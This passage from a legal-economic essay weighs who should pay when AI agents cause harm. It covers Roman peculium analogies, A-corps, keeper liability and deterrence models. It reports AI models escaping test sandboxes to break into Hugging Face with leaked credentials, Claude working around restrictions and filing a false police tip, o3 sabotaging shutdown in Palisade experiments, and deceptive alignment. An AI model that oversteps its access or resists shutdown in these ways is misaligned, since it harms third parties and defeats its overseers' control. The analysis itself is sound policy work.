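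If a warning shifts liability to the customer, developers also have a reason to warn about everything. Courts would have to ask whether a warning helped the customer decide. They should give a lot of weight to a sentence telling the wholesaler that the agent sometimes tries passwords it finds online, and almost none to a general statement that AI makes mistakes.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

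In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 14 Hugging Face login credentials that the models found exposed online helped them break in. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

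OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, first praised OpenAI for its help, then asked it for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Delangue preferred this request to a lawsuit, as TechSpot reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. In August, OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred", paused some of its training and tightened its security, but its account mentions no compensation.

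Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest group, did sue. On 29 September it asked a California court to ban OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST says it has the right to sue because it diverted work and resources to the incident. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

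California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November by suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. He is seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation too.

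By early December there was no public sign that OpenAI had paid Hugging Face or anyone else, or been penalised. The pending cases may not lead to large payments. LASST is seeking a court order, not damages, and any civil penalties would go to public authorities. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general refers to 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000, though courts have some freedom in how they count. A court order to change how OpenAI develops its models could cost it far more.

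If Hugging Face did sue, it might not need to argue that OpenAI is liable for someone else's conduct, because OpenAI's own admissions support an ordinary negligence claim. OpenAI admits that a team saw models reaching the internet without permission in late May, and that its monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI could answer that the models used security flaws nobody knew about, but it was testing them on that skill. AB 316 would prevent it from relying on its own description of the models' acts as ones "that no human directed".

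### Claude on real websites

Anthropic had two sets of incidents in 2026. In the first, it ran tests with an outside partner and told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because someone had misconfigured them. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how three Claude models then got into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic discovered this in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own records. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

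Then, in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam, so it probably wasted little more than some police staff time. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to find and report the tip, which they called unacceptable.

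Anthropic accepted some responsibility by disclosing the incidents and cutting off live internet access in its internal tests. It described the impact as minimal. As with OpenAI, no payment or penalty had become public by early December, although the FTC is reportedly investigating both companies. A fine for the false tip would be hard to justify under ordinary criminal law, because the offence of making a false report normally requires a person who knows the report is false, and no employee knew about this one.

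The victims in both sets of incidents depended on Anthropic to tell them what had happened. An organisation that never notices a break-in can't sue over it, so a company that searches its own records and publishes the results takes on a legal risk that a less honest company avoids. Penalties for late disclosure would reduce the advantage of staying silent. Ferguson has suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that hide data breaches might extend to AI developers.

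### The wholesaler's case in four places

The supplier could sue a careless wholesaler for negligence in British Columbia, Germany, Singapore or California. They would then mainly argue over whether deleted orders count as damaged property or as purely financial loss, which courts are less willing to compensate. The supplier has a much weaker case if the wholesaler took every reasonable precaution.

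In British Columbia, the *Moffatt* decision wouldn't help the supplier. Moffatt won because he relied on information on the airline's website, whereas the supplier didn't rely on any statement. The decision would be a useful precedent if the agent had instead emailed the supplier a false promise to pay for a shipment and the supplier had sent the goods.

The supplier can't recover anything in Germany under the Product Liability Directive, because the supplier is a company and the orders were business data. The ruling against Google concerns published statements, so it doesn't cover a deletion. Under ordinary German tort law, unlike English or American law, an employer can usually escape liability for a worker's wrong by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. So even if a German court treated the agent like an employee, a careful wholesaler would probably not have to pay.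 The supplier might do better suing the developer, but it would have to prove that the developer was at fault.

Singapore's courts use the same basic test for a duty of care whether the loss is physical or financial, so the supplier faces one fewer obstacle there. It must still prove that the wholesaler was careless, and a wholesaler that had followed the government's framework, restricting access and requiring human approval of unusual actions, would have a good defence.

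The outcome is hardest to predict in California. AB 316 stops the wholesaler from blaming the agent, but the supplier still needs a legal claim. The state's computer crime law lets victims sue over unauthorised access if someone accessed the system knowingly. Perplexity designed its agent to log into Amazon, but nobody at the wholesaler knew about the leaked password. LASST's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI is responsible for what they did. The supplier could try the same argument. If a court accepted that an agent's knowledge counts as the company's, the wholesaler could be liable for the $10 million however careful it had been. But LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees knew about the access or deliberately ignored it, so the court could decide the case on what the humans knew.

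## How AI agents differ from the people institutions sponsor

Courts have so far mostly had to decide which company should pay when an AI agent causes harm. But older forms of sponsorship also assumed that the sponsored party was a single person who had something at stake and stayed much the same from month to month. A human buyer who broke into the supplier's system could lose his job, his savings and perhaps his freedom, whatever happened to the wholesaler, while an AI purchasing agent has none of these to lose.

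### Nothing to repay and nothing to fear

An AI agent owns nothing, so a sponsor cannot recover its losses from it. This hardly matters for vicarious liability, because few employers seem to recover damages from their employees, but it matters much more for a guarantee. The surety for the school builder could charge a modest premium because the builder's owners had promised to repay any loss from their own savings. A surety for an AI agent would have to get that promise from the deployer or the developer, so it would in effect be judging that company's finances.

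Dismissal and prison don't deter an AI agent, which is a bigger problem for vicarious liability. An employer that pays for accidents can threaten to sack a careless driver, and the driver also risks prosecution. Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system that holds Walmart, and not the killer, responsible for an employee's killing spree. Walmart often couldn't know what the employee was planning, while the employee could prevent the killings simply by not committing them. They argue that companies using AI agents are in a similar position, because checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. Vouching is weaker too, because social pressure doesn't work on software, and the South African borrowers seem to have got their friends to repay by pressing them after the loan was made.

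Threats can affect how AI models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the machine held their only copy. Fear of a sanction can keep an employee honest, but these models interfered with the sanction itself, and nothing in the results suggests that they would have behaved better to avoid it.

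A court would also have to decide what to punish. Arbel and colleagues describe identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. Switching off one copy of an agent while a thousand others keep running may have as little effect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares a sanctioned agent that returns as a clone with fresh credentials to a "phoenix company", which abandons its debts and reopens under another name.

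### One flaw in a thousand copies

Copying causes a different problem, mainly for sureties. Suppose a surety bonds 1,000 companies against losses caused by their buyers. Each company has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, so the surety expects to pay 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year. It keeps $20 million available. For simplicity, assume it never recovers any of what it pays.

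If the buyers are people who make unrelated mistakes, the surety will usually pay for between 4 and 16 losses a year, and it runs out of money only if there are more than 20. Suppose every company replaces its buyer with a copy of the same agent, and the whole risk comes from one flaw that has a 1 percent chance of surfacing each year. In most years there are no losses, but if the flaw surfaces, all 1,000 companies cause a loss and the surety owes $1 billion. The last row of the table combines the two kinds of risk, giving each company a 0.9 percent chance of a loss of its own and a 0.1 percent chance of one from the shared flaw.

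| How losses arise | Expected cost per year | Chance that $20 million is too little | Usual shortfall when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | 0.15% | $1–2 million |
| All from one shared flaw | $10 million | 1% | $980 million |
| One-tenth from a shared flaw | $10 million | 0.14% | $980 million |

The expected cost is the same in every row, so a surety that considered only averages would charge the same premium for each. In the mixed case, the surety runs out of money about as rarely as with human buyers, but when it does, most victims get almost nothing.

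Finding more customers doesn't protect the surety against a shared flaw. If losses were independent, going from 1,000 to 10,000 companies would reduce the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly total varies, from about 31 percent of the expected cost to about 10 percent. But if all 10,000 companies shared one flaw, the bill would be $10 billion, ten times as large as before. Saving up is not much better. If each of the 1,000 companies paid $20,000 a year, the surety would need 50 years to collect $1 billion, and there is a nearly 40 percent chance that the flaw would surface before then.

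Real portfolios would fall somewhere in between. Deployers give their agents different tools and permissions, so a flaw that ruins one company may do nothing at another. Sureties already know about correlated losses, since builders tend to fail together in a recession. They could limit how many of their customers use any one model. A developer can also repair every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff. But Heine and Quintavalla (2023) warn in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that networks of AIs that learn from each other may make risks more correlated, for example in stock markets. Even companies using different agents could then fail together.

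### Vetting that goes out of date

A security clearance assumes that the person who turns up for work is more or less the same person the investigators checked. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced its planks until none of the originals was left. A developer can replace the weights of the agent's model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the deployer can rewrite the agent's instructions, and its stored memories build up. Arbel and colleagues don't think philosophy can settle when the agent has become a different one.

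On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted its training signals, including users' feedback. A clinic that had tested the model on 24 April would have learned very little about how it would respond to patients the next day. An authority could make its approval lapse whenever the model changes, but developers also use updates to fix security flaws. If every new version needed weeks of vetting, agents would keep running with known flaws in the meantime.

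Even an unchanged agent may behave differently in use than it did during testing. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy that urinates in the living room. The puppy may learn not to urinate anywhere in the house, or it may learn only to avoid the living room, and the owner won't find out which until the puppy gets into the bedroom. Some AI safety researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise.

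People also perform for examiners, and Jia Tan did so for more than two years. But an investigator can talk to a job applicant's old neighbours and colleagues, who saw him in everyday life, while a new version of a model has no record of everyday use to check. This especially weakens clearances and vouching, because both rely on past conduct to predict future conduct. A trading partner who has dealt with the wholesaler's agent for a year can only really vouch for the versions it dealt with.

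### The Roman peculium

Some writers have looked to ancient Rome for a way to back an AI agent's dealings with money. From the second century BC, Roman masters increasingly had enslaved people run their shops, ships and other businesses. Traders were reluctant to deal with these enslaved people because nobody could sue them, and the older civil law didn't require masters to honour their contracts either. According to Heine and Quintavalla, the praetors, the magistrates in charge of lawsuits, gradually introduced six remedies against the master.

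The best known of these remedies relied on the *peculium*, property that the master owned but set aside for the enslaved person to manage. A creditor could sue the master for up to the value of the peculium. Suppose the peculium was worth 10,000 sesterces, and the enslaved manager owed 12,000 to a wine merchant and 3,000 to his master. The master took his 3,000 first, which left 7,000 for the merchant. If the master had known about the trading, another remedy allowed the merchant to share the peculium with him in proportion to what each was owed, so the merchant received 8,000.

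The cap did not apply when a master had appointed someone to run a shop or a ship, or had ordered a particular deal. The master then owed the full amount for dealings within that authority. Zwalve, in *Callistus's Case*, describes a dispute over this limit from about 222. Callistus had made a contract with an enslaved man whose owner refused to pay more than the peculium, and he asked the emperor whether he could sue the owner for the rest. Under the rules Heine and Quintavalla describe, he could sue for the rest if the owner had put the man in charge of the business.

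The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium" for robots, which Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* presents as an alternative to making them legal persons. Leibo and colleagues suggest it could be an escrow account, registered capital or insurance. Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, had already sketched a scheme in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), in which a public register would show who owns each agent, how much money backs it, and how much of that money might still be needed to cover earlier deals. If an agent had $100,000 behind it and $70,000 of possible claims, a seller would know that only $30,000 was available for a new deal. A bank or insurer would hold the full sum at first, and insurance could replace part of it as the risk became clearer. The owner of an unregistered agent would be liable for everything it did.

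Unlike the Roman peculium, a digital one would reduce liability. *Early elements of the corporate form* observes that Rome created limited liability by making masters, who had previously owed nothing on these contracts, liable up to the value of the peculium. If the wholesaler's agent orders $50,000 of parts today, the wholesaler normally owes $50,000, and a digital peculium of $20,000 would reduce that to $20,000. Sellers might accept this loss in exchange for certainty about the money. The Roman fund also gave the enslaved manager a reason to trade well, because he could often use it to buy his freedom. Katz admits it is difficult to see how such an incentive could apply to software.

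The main weakness of the peculium is that it covered only contracts. When an enslaved person injured someone or damaged property, a separate rule called noxal liability made the master hand him over to the victim, although masters usually paid compensation instead. Maritime law has a similar remedy, as Leibo and colleagues explain: a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. This works because a ship is valuable and there is only one of it. But if the wholesaler handed its purchasing agent over to the supplier, the wholesaler could start another copy the same day.

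Heine and Quintavalla reply that the peculium should not be copied on its own. They point to the remedies that had no cap, and suggest liability insurance for harm outside contracts. Katz would lift the cap for fraud and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone. The supplier lost orders but nobody was hurt, so it would fall outside Katz's exceptions and depend on the insurance. An insurer covering many copies of one agent faces the same problem with shared flaws as the surety. Roman experience also gives little reason to expect a fund of this kind to support very large dealings. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses*, find that most slave-run businesses were small or medium-sized, partly because they had trouble getting credit.

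Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* objects to schemes like these in general, because nobody can foresee all the complications that a technology with so many uses will cause. The Roman history somewhat supports this objection, since the praetors added their remedies one at a time as new kinds of trade created new disputes. Heine and Quintavalla recommend the same gradual approach for AI.

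### A corporation run by AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would go further and create a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. AIs would run it and humans would own it. A public register would list the owners, which would help trace an action to a person.

Whoever sets up an A-corp gives a managing AI a secret digital key, which it uses to sign the company's acts. The manager can issue certificates with narrower powers to other AIs. One AI might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Before a bank makes a transfer, its computers check the signature and the limits against the register. Anything signed within those limits counts as the company's act, so nobody has to decide whether seventeen copies of Claude are one agent or many. The company also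 can't argue that a junior AI misunderstood its orders.

Certificates suit purchases and bank transfers better than break-ins. A purchasing agent that enters a supplier's system with a leaked password doesn't have to show a certificate, and if it doesn't show one, the law would treat the A-corp as having done nothing. Arbel and colleagues want to require agents to present certificates in dealings with the public, require businesses to check them, and punish anyone who evades the rules. That would keep unregistered agents from dealing with honest businesses, but it would help less against an agent that already has a working password.

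Their most ambitious claim is that A-corps would respond to sanctions even if the AIs in charge feared nothing. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. Suppose an A-corp that manages a warehouse has $500,000 and a court orders it to pay $300,000 in damages. It would then have less to spend on stock and computing time, so an AI that plans ahead to keep the warehouse full should avoid acts that lead to lawsuits. It should also be careful about which other AIs it gives control to. In one of their examples, a copy of Claude booking a flight to Istanbul might let another copy, which is booking one to Copenhagen, look up cars to the airport but not spend the travel budget. An A-corp whose managers get this wrong will run out of money and close, so over time the better-run ones should survive.

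Some critics say that this treats software as if it had desires. Arbel and colleagues reply that they are only predicting behaviour, and that an agent which already changes its plans when a tool is slow or expensive should also adjust to legal costs. In their online simulation, language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This is a reasonable answer about desires, but timing is still a problem. The simulation shows the model the penalties, whereas an agent that has to fill an order by Friday may finish its work two years before a court awards damages. Bankruptcy will still eliminate badly run A-corps, but only after they have hurt people, and if they all use the same model, many may fail at once.

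The more serious objection is that an A-corp shields its human owner. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had put into the company. If the wholesaler ran its purchasing through an A-corp with $200,000, the supplier could recover 2 percent of its $10 million. Without the A-corp, a court that held the wholesaler liable could reach all its assets.

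Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability still leaves owners with much to lose. Courts could make owners pay personally if they gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used the A-corp for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively. Owners would also remain liable for their own negligence and for any wrong they ordered. If no human could practicably have prevented the harm, they argue, making the owner pay deters nobody and may be unfair. They also argue that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, but they are willing to drop it if experience shows that owners need to bear more of the loss.

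This answers the objection fairly well for careless owners, but it does little for the victim of a careful one. An owner who can't prevent a particular break-in can still decide how many agents to run and what they can reach. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might also pay itself all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it, which would remove both the victim's compensation and the AI's reason to be careful. They expect trading partners to avoid companies that couldn't pay for damage, but they accept that a stranger such as the supplier never gets that choice.

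In an abstract published by Marginal Revolution, Shruti Rajagopalan objects that legal personhood alone provides no representative, no assets and no way to stop an agent's activity. An A-corp does have recorded owners and can hold money, but her alternative, based partly on the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries, would also require proof of the ability to pay and a way to suspend the agent. Undark (2026) published a moral version of this objection, that treating an AI as a person tempts people to shift their own responsibility for what happens onto it. For example, a company whose A-corp had just gone bankrupt would have a reason to blame the A-corp.

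### Keepers of dangerous animals

A dog can't commit a tort, but the law has long had ways of making its owner pay. The Harvard proposal to classify AI agents like dogs and their wild relatives builds on this. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that it draws on medieval English law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems into four groups:

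| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could serve cheese nibbled by a rat | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

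The owner pays for harm caused by agents in the left-hand column, and pit bulls also need closer regulation. The creator of a fox might be liable for releasing a malicious model on purpose or for extreme carelessness. If a wolf causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

Under English law's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. For other animals, the keeper is generally liable without fault only if the harm came from a dangerous trait that the keeper knew about. Liability doesn't depend on whether the animal did anything wrong, so a similar statute for AI agents would avoid the main obstacle to vicarious liability, which is that software can't commit a tort.

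If such a statute treated the wholesaler's purchasing agent like a tiger, the wholesaler would owe the supplier $10 million even though it had been careful. If the statute treated the agent like a dog, liability would depend on what the wholesaler knew about the agent's habits. The supplier could point out that if one copy of the agent tries leaked passwords, the others probably do too, and that the developer could warn every deployer at once. But if the agent had been updated, the wholesaler could argue that it knew only the old version's habits.

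Critics tell Weinstock that no agent is a true wolf, because somebody always made it or set it to work. He replies in the Harvard Gazette interview that agents may eventually direct other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the harm to a human decision. Under the Animals Act, the last keeper of a stray remains liable until somebody else becomes its keeper. A similar rule would help with abandoned agents, because whoever switched one on would still have to answer for it after losing interest.

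The proposal also treats having an owner as nearly the same thing as being under control. Farrar describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as one version of a wolf, but OpenAI had built them, was running them, and admitted it within weeks. They were more like a dog that had slipped its lead, and a dog's escape doesn't free its owner from liability.

If an agent has no traceable keeper, the scheme has nobody to hold liable. Weinstock proposes rewarding such agents for becoming domesticated, as wolves supposedly did when they found food at the edge of a village. The reward could be access to websites that require his identifying tags, and perhaps eventually the right to incorporate. This could work for an agent that needs a bank account, but it would do little about one that gets in with stolen passwords. Incorporation would also bring back the question of whether the company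 has any money.

Keeper liability works better than a single surety when many agents share a flaw. In the example of 1,000 companies, each keeper would owe $1 million, which many businesses could pay, while the surety would owe $1 billion and have only $20 million to pay it. The advantage disappears if all the companies have the same insurer.

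## How a sponsor's liability changes care and the decision to deploy

A zoo that has to pay for every injury its tigers cause can build stronger cages or keep fewer tigers. Similarly, a company that is liable for the harm its AI agents cause can watch them more closely or run fewer of them. Economists distinguish between the care level, which is how carefully someone does something, and the activity level, which is how much of it they do. A legal rule can improve one without changing the other, so a rule that makes companies watch their agents closely may still let them run too many.

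### The wholesaler's decision

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. For a single agent, it needs only four quantities. V is what the deployer gains from the agent in a year, x is what it spends on monitoring, p(x) is the chance of harm given that spending, and h is the size of the harm. Deploying the agent is worthwhile if

V − x − p(x)h > 0

Suppose the purchasing agent would save the wholesaler $130,000 a year. Without monitoring, the agent has a 2 percent chance each year of doing $10 million of harm to a supplier. Monitoring costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent.

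| | Monitoring | Expected harm | Total cost | Gain minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without monitoring | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | −$70,000 |
| Agent with monitoring | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | −$20,000 |

Monitoring is a good investment because it prevents $150,000 of expected harm for $100,000. But even with monitoring, the agent costs more than it saves, so the best decision is not to use it.

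A wholesaler that is strictly liable and has enough money to pay will make that decision on its own. It bears every cost in the table, so a choice that is bad for everyone combined is also bad for the wholesaler.

Under negligence, the wholesaler will monitor the agent, because otherwise a court would find it careless and it would face $200,000 a year in expected damages. If it monitors, it owes nothing for any harm the agent still does. Its only cost is the $100,000 for monitoring, so it deploys the agent and makes $30,000 a year. The supplier bears the remaining $50,000 of expected harm, which leaves the two companies together $20,000 worse off than if the agent had never been used. Courts could in theory call it negligent to use the agent at all, but they usually judge only how carefully someone acted. Shavell suggests this is because a court would struggle to work out the right amount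 of an activity.

If the agent saved $160,000 instead of $130,000, the wholesaler would monitor and deploy it under either rule, and the agent would be worth having.

Strict liability has another advantage when a court can't verify every precaution a company takes. Suppose an employee could cut the risk further, from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, by reading the alerts instead of clicking them away. Reading them takes $20,000 worth of her time and prevents $30,000 of expected harm. If nobody can prove afterwards whether she read them, a wholesaler facing a negligence rule saves the $20,000, while a strictly liable wholesaler has her read them.

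The drawback is that victims may become careless. A supplier that always recovers its full loss has little reason to change a leaked password. Courts can deal with this by denying damages to careless victims, and Shavell shows that both sides then have reason to take proper care. But no rule based only on care can also lead both sides to the right level of activity. Whoever escapes the loss by being careful will do too much of the activity, whether that is running purchasing agents or connecting systems to the internet.

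### When contracts undo the law's choice

All this assumes that the party the law makes liable ultimately bears the loss. Contracts can shift the loss to another party, as they can between an employer and an employee who are both able to pay and can bargain easily. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) examines when contracts will do this.

The wholesaler and the developer of its agent could shift the loss in this way if each could pay $10 million. If the supplier can sue only the developer, the developer will add about $50,000 to its annual fee and insist that the wholesaler monitor the agent. If the supplier can sue only the wholesaler, the fee doesn't change and the wholesaler bears the risk. Either way, the agent costs the wholesaler an extra $150,000, so the wholesaler won't deploy it for a gain of $130,000.

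The equivalence fails if bargaining is expensive compared with the risk. A small business that clicks "accept" on a developer's standard terms won't hire a lawyer to renegotiate who bears a remote risk of a lawsuit, so the loss will probably stay where the law and those terms put it.

It also fails if one party can't pay, because the two gain by leaving the liability with the poorer one. Sykes calculates the gain as the unpaid part of the judgment multiplied by its probability. If the law held only the AI agent responsible, the wholesaler would escape liability for the entire $200,000 of expected harm and would have no reason to monitor, and no contract with its software could give it one.

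In Sykes's account, making the employer liable works best when the employer can easily see how careful the worker is, because it can then give orders and dismiss anyone who ignores them. If it can see only whether an accident happened, it has to rely on bonuses and penalties, and a penalty has no effect on a worker who would already lose everything he has. Employer liability could even make the worker less careful. Suppose a small contractor runs the agent for the wholesaler and would lose its $80,000 fee if anything went wrong. If a new law makes the wholesaler liable, the wholesaler may cut the fee to $60,000 to cover its risk, and the contractor then has $20,000 less to lose. Sykes thinks this effect is usually minor and that the benefit of having fewer risky businesses will normally outweigh it.

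A company can't withhold a fee from an AI agent as it can from a contractor, but it can often monitor the agent more easily. It can read the agent's logs and restrict its permissions. It is harder to ensure that the people responsible for reading the logs do so.

### Companies that can't pay

A company with few assets is partly judgment-proof, in the sense used in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). For a company that owns $2 million, a $10 million judgment is no worse than a $2 million one, because either would bankrupt it.

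Suppose a competitor of the wholesaler owns only $2 million and could use the same agent for the same gain of $130,000. Under strict liability, running the agent unmonitored costs the competitor 2 percent of $2 million, or $40,000 a year, and leaves a profit of $90,000. Monitoring would raise the cost to $100,000 plus 0.5 percent of $2 million, or $110,000, and leave a profit of $20,000. The competitor therefore deploys the agent without monitoring, which is the worst outcome in the first table. The richer wholesaler would not have deployed it at all.

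The level of assets at which monitoring starts to pay is easy to find. For a company with assets A, up to $10 million, the expected costs are:

- without monitoring: 0.02A
- with monitoring: $100,000 + 0.005A

The two are equal when 0.015A = $100,000, so A is about $6.7 million. A poorer company prefers to take its chances. (This treats the monitoring budget as separate from the assets a victim could seize, which makes very little difference.)

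Under negligence, monitoring becomes worthwhile once A reaches $5 million. A company that monitors avoids all liability, so it only has to compare the $100,000 cost of monitoring with the expected liability of 0.02A if it doesn't monitor. Schweizer (2011), in *Vicarious Liability and the Intensity Principle*, proves a more general result for employers who must pay to monitor their workers and may be short of money themselves. For any given standard of care, negligence gives these employers at least as strong a reason to be careful as strict liability does.

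| Company's assets | Strict liability, gain of $130,000 | Strict liability, gain of $160,000 | Negligence, either gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Deploys without monitoring | Deploys without monitoring | Deploys without monitoring |
| $6 million | Deploys without monitoring | Deploys without monitoring | Deploys with monitoring |
| $8 million or more | Doesn't deploy | Deploys with monitoring | Deploys with monitoring |

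In the second column, no company monitors the agent. Companies with less than $6.5 million deploy it, and richer ones don't. Strict liability has kept out the companies that could have compensated a victim. van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, find the same tendency in whole industries. Unless large firms have some other advantage, liability gives small ones a cost advantage, because they can avoid paying in full for a disaster.

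Economists have argued about whether a poor company might instead be too careful. Victims would take the company's money after an accident anyway, so spending it on safety in a sense comes at a discount. A 1990 analysis by Beard found that a company could therefore spend more on care than it should. Van ’t Veld and his co-authors reply that a company run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it for victims, so every dollar spent on care would cost the shareholders a full dollar. This seems right for a company with attentive owners, but it isn't reassuring, because the money is gone before the accident.

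Shavell considers several remedies, each with a weakness. A rule that only companies with $10 million may run the agent would keep out the $2 million competitor, even if the agent would save that company $300,000 a year, far more than the expected harm. Compulsory insurance is less crude because the company only has to afford the premium. Ignoring the insurer's own expenses, $10 million of cover costs about $50,000 if the company monitors the agent and $200,000 if it doesn't, provided the insurer can check. Even a poor company then pays for the harm its agent can be expected to cause.

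But compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't check whether a company monitors its agent. A company might have $8 million in assets and an agent that saves $250,000. Without insurance, it monitors the agent because its own money is at risk. If it is fully insured at a premium that doesn't depend on what it does, it has no reason to monitor. The insurer expects this and charges $200,000. That is still less than the agent saves, so the company deploys it, and the risk to suppliers rises from 0.5 to 2 percent.

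### When a sponsor is too cautious

So far, we have counted only the deployer's gain as a benefit of the agent. Now suppose the agent would also help the shops that buy from the wholesaler run out of stock less often, without raising the prices they pay, and that this is worth $60,000 a year to them. The total benefit is then $130,000 + $60,000 = $190,000, and the total cost with monitoring is still $150,000, so deploying the agent would make everyone together $40,000 better off. A strictly liable wholesaler still refuses to deploy it, because the wholesaler would bear the whole cost and receive only $130,000 of the benefit.

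Herbosch raises the same problem about autonomous cars, which protect pedestrians who pay the manufacturer nothing. A subsidy of a little over $20,000 would solve it here. The negligence rule, under which the wholesaler monitors and deploys the agent, would also solve it, but only because the shops' gain happens to be large enough. If the shops gained $10,000 instead of $60,000, the wholesaler would still deploy the agent under negligence, even though the total cost would exceed the total benefit.

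Fear of a large loss can also make a sponsor too cautious. Suppose the wholesaler owns $12 million in the version where the agent saves $160,000. It makes an average of $10,000 a year from a monitored agent, but has a 0.5 percent chance of losing most of what it owns. Many owners would turn that down. Shavell shows that if the liable party is averse to risk and can't insure, the best level of damages is somewhat below the harm. Insurance normally solves this problem, but it has to be cheap. Fair cover would cost $50,000, and if the insurer adds 20 percent for its expenses, the wholesaler's $10,000 profit is gone.

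Sponsors can also be too bold. If the supplier's customers lose money because of the deleted orders and can't sue for it, the wholesaler pays for less than the harm it causes and will take too much risk. Whether sponsors are too cautious overall depends on which costs and benefits they can ignore, which is likely to vary a lot between uses of AI.

### Harm that nobody could have prevented

Arbel and colleagues claim that making an owner pay for unpreventable harm "supplies no deterrence." This is true of how much care the owner takes but not, in general, of whether and how much the owner deploys the agent.

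Suppose the wholesaler can run up to four purchasing agents, each for a different line of goods. The first would save it $200,000 a year, the second $120,000, the third $70,000 and the fourth $30,000. Each has a 0.5 percent chance of doing $10 million of harm, and the wholesaler can't reduce that chance. If it never has to pay for unpreventable harm, it runs all four. If it is strictly liable, each agent costs it $50,000 in expected damages, so it drops the fourth, which cuts expected harm by a quarter without anyone taking more care.

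In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a review of this literature, Kraakman (1998) makes the same point about employers who can't control their workers. He adds the condition that the worker must also be strictly liable. If the law counts only careless acts as wrongs, the employer doesn't pay for accidents that careful workers cause and will run too large a business. Similarly, if a deployer were liable only when its AI agent fell below some standard of reasonable conduct, the wholesaler's calculation would leave out part of the risk.

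Harm that nobody could prevent on the night an agent goes wrong may have been avoidable months earlier, when the wholesaler chose which agent to buy. If a rival developer sells an agent with a risk of 0.2 percent, a strictly liable wholesaler should be willing to pay up to $30,000 a year more for it. A wholesaler that isn't liable for unpreventable harm wouldn't pay anything extra, so developers would have less reason to build safer agents.

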